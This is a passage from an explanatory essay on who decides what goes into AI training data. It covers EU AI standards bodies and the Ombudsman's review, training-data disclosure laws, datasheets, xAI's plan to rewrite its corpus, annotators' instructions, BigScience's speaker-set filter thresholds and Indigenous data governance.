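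Other safeguards have had some effect. Any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and national bodies then vote. The quality management standard failed its first vote because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. It drew 1,288 comments before a later version passed. Commission officials also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

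The Commission's review works well for catching a mismatch like this one, because the Act specifies which risks count. It helps much less in deciding how large a gap between groups is tolerable, because the Act sets no threshold. The European Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the law. In an earlier reply, the European Commission (2025) described itself as "not responsible for the content they produce".

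Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates EU institutions. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that access to agendas, minutes and the list of participants remained an issue. The EU's top court had ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it had not considered the papers behind them. The Commission thought it had to refuse access to those papers because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

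In her decision of 25 November, Anjinho found no maladministration by the Commission, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that it reviews the substance of the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made a series of suggestions, which it doesn't have to follow. Her office made the request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

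### What developers disclose

JTC 21 at least publishes its drafts for comment, whereas developers of language models usually make similar choices about sources and filters in private.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data under twelve headings, including where the data came from and how the developer cleaned them. The EU requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a general-purpose model's training content. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) finds the first summaries vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a list that would describe the training data of most large chatbots.

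Orr's main objection is that even a detailed list of contents would show what is in a dataset but not why it is there. For instance, companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers collect first. Earlier research found that these priorities can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

The description "web pages filtered for quality" fits both GPT-3's data and the Pile's, although GPT-3's filter was much stricter. The Pile's makers published the reason for their filter setting, so others can challenge it.

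In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first appeared in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones electronics makers supply with their components. It would explain why someone created the dataset, who paid for it, what is missing, how people collected and labelled the data, which uses to avoid, and who will maintain it. A buyer could learn from a datasheet that the hiring table covers only people who applied.

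Orr points out that documentation such as datasheets tends to turn a messy process into a tidy story after the event, which hides the points at which someone could have chosen differently. Gebru and colleagues partly anticipated this by advising dataset creators to read a datasheet's questions before collecting any data. A log that developers keep as they work would be better still, if it included the options they rejected. But companies facing copyright lawsuits have good reason not to write those options down.

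### Rewriting the corpus

One developer announced a value judgement about training data in advance. In June 2025 Elon Musk posted on X that his company xAI would use its Grok model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then train a new model on the result. He thought existing models had learned from far too much garbage. He also asked users to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

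The aim is reasonable, since convincing falsehoods can harm a model. But Musk didn't explain who would decide what counted as an error in harder cases. A few days earlier, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and Musk had called this "objectively false". The answer depends on which incidents one counts as political and who classifies them. The researcher Gary Marcus accused Musk of planning to rewrite history to fit his views.

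Rewriting also gives a developer more power than filtering does. A filter can remove pages, but it leaves the rest as their authors wrote them. A model that rewrites every page can make a thousand independent sources agree, and a model trained on them could learn the first model's position as if it were a consensus. If Grok is wrong about a subject, it is also bad at identifying which pages on that subject need correcting.

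Musk's openness let people criticise the plan early. But his post doesn't show what xAI later did. To check that, outsiders would need to compare the original pages with the rewritten ones. xAI has challenged California's disclosure law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. Orr reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

### Annotators and their instructions

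Annotators handle the data most closely but often have the least say in how it is labelled. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They found that the categories came mainly from clients and reached annotators through managers, and that most people involved treated this as normal. Other researchers usually blame biased labels on annotators' own prejudices.

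Miceli and Julian Posada reached a similar conclusion in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), which draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews about data work in Venezuela and Argentina. The instructions reflected the clients' view of the world, and workers who badly needed the money followed them even when the categories seemed wrong.

Recruiting a more diverse group of annotators may therefore not fix the labels. If the instructions offer only "male" and "female", annotators from any background will produce the same two labels. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' attitudes do matter when they are asked for their own opinion, so both explanations can be right for different tasks.

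Clients have a legitimate reason to give instructions, since labels are hard to use if they don't follow a common rule. But they could also pay annotators to report cases that don't fit the categories, and then revise the categories. Regular reviews of disagreements, like those in Barrett and Sherman's project, would be a good time to do this.

### Fluent speakers and filter thresholds

BigScience, a project of more than a thousand mostly volunteer researchers, gave participants more control. It built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human and 13 programming languages, to train the language model BLOOM. Hugo Laurençon, Lucile Saulnier and colleagues describe the work in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2022).

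About 62% of the text came from sources that participants picked and documented. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a collection of web pages from Common Crawl. BigScience defined high-quality text as "written by humans for humans", regardless of its subject or grammar. The filters were supposed to remove only material like spam and broken pages. People were to decide which subjects and sources belonged in the corpus, and they could be asked to explain their choices.

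The filters measured features such as how repetitive a page is and how many common short words it contains. Fluent speakers chose the thresholds and word lists for their own languages. A rule written for English would miss differences between languages. Basque, for instance, attaches "the" to the end of a noun, so a good Basque page may contain fewer short words than an English one. Someone who reads Basque can look at the pages on either side of a threshold and see whether it is in the right place.

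The choice of languages also depended on who took part. BigScience began with some of the most widely spoken languages, and any three or more fluent participants could add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its filtering. The final corpus had no German, Russian or Japanese. English supplied about 30% of the text and Swahili about 0.02%, so Swahili speakers could decide how to filter Swahili pages but had very little influence on the model as a whole.

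It is harder to say whether the speakers' thresholds improved BLOOM. A fair test would compare two models that differed only in who set the thresholds. But the case for involving speakers doesn't depend entirely on that result, because people who can read a language can at least spot unusable text, as Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers did.

### Authority over data about a people

Choosing a threshold assumes that the text will go into the dataset. Some communities want to decide that first. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019, and Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues explained them the next year in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*. The letters stand for:

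- collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data
- authority to control: they should have a say in how others collect, use and share the data
- responsibility: people who work with the data should show how this supports Indigenous peoples
- ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout

The principles were a response to the FAIR principles for scientific data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four criteria and still harm the people they describe.

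In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, believing it was for a study of diabetes, which was common in the tribe. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and some of the results contradicted the tribe's own account of where it came from. None of the tribe's objections concerned the accuracy of the data. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

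Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, controls the speech data it collected to build AI. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and in ten days it collected about 300 hours of speech from about 2,500 people. It used the recordings to build speech recognition, and others can use them only on terms meant to benefit Māori. People may have been more willing to contribute because they trusted the organisation.

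This works best for data that a community still holds. A developer who has already downloaded a web page can ignore its authors' wishes, and removing the page later doesn't remove what a finished model learned from it.

### Problems with participation

Unlike most groups, Te Hiku and the Havasupai also had an institution that could speak for them with some authority. No institution can do the same for women or for speakers of African American English. Even a recognised council may disagree with some of its own members. BigScience avoided the problem with its rule of three speakers, which required linguistic skill instead of a mandate. Three fluent speakers can say whether a page is readable Swahili, but they have no special right to decide which Swahili opinions a model should learn from.

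Cost is a smaller obstacle than the size of the datasets suggests, at least for some decisions, because people who set a threshold need to read only a sample. Reading all of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, at 250 words a minute would take about 375,000 working years. But if three speakers of each of ROOTS' 46 languages each read 200 pages, at two minutes a page, they would need 920 hours in total, which any large developer could afford.

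A random sample of 200 pages can reveal common problems but tends to miss rare ones. African American English made up 0.07% of C4, so a sample of that size would probably contain none. Developers who want to know how a filter treats a small group have to search for that group's pages, as Dodge and colleagues did, and then pay people who can judge them.

Participants will also disagree, and a compromise halfway between their positions can be less fair than it sounds. For example, the children's company wanted to remove pages with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, while the medical company's cut-off was 80%. If they had to share a dataset and settled on 50%, they would remove the same 100 pages as the medical company's own cut-off, because none of the 1,000 pages has a probability between 50% and 80%. The children's company would have conceded everything without noticing. It would do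 better to negotiate over the 200 disputed pages, perhaps keeping the medical ones and removing the rest.

A more basic worry is that an organisation can consult people and then do what it had already planned. The best evidence that it didn't is a decision that changed. STANDING Together's experts were still changing its recommendations for health data at their final meeting, and BigScience used the thresholds its speakers chose. By contrast, the annotators whom Miceli and colleagues observed worked on every label but changed none of the categories.

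The evidence of civil society's influence on JTC 21 is mixed. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups, but Camille Dornier, who followed the work for a European consumer organisation, said the votes would show whether that difference lasted. The quality management standard did change between its failed vote and its approval, but outsiders can't easily find out whose comments changed it because CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential.
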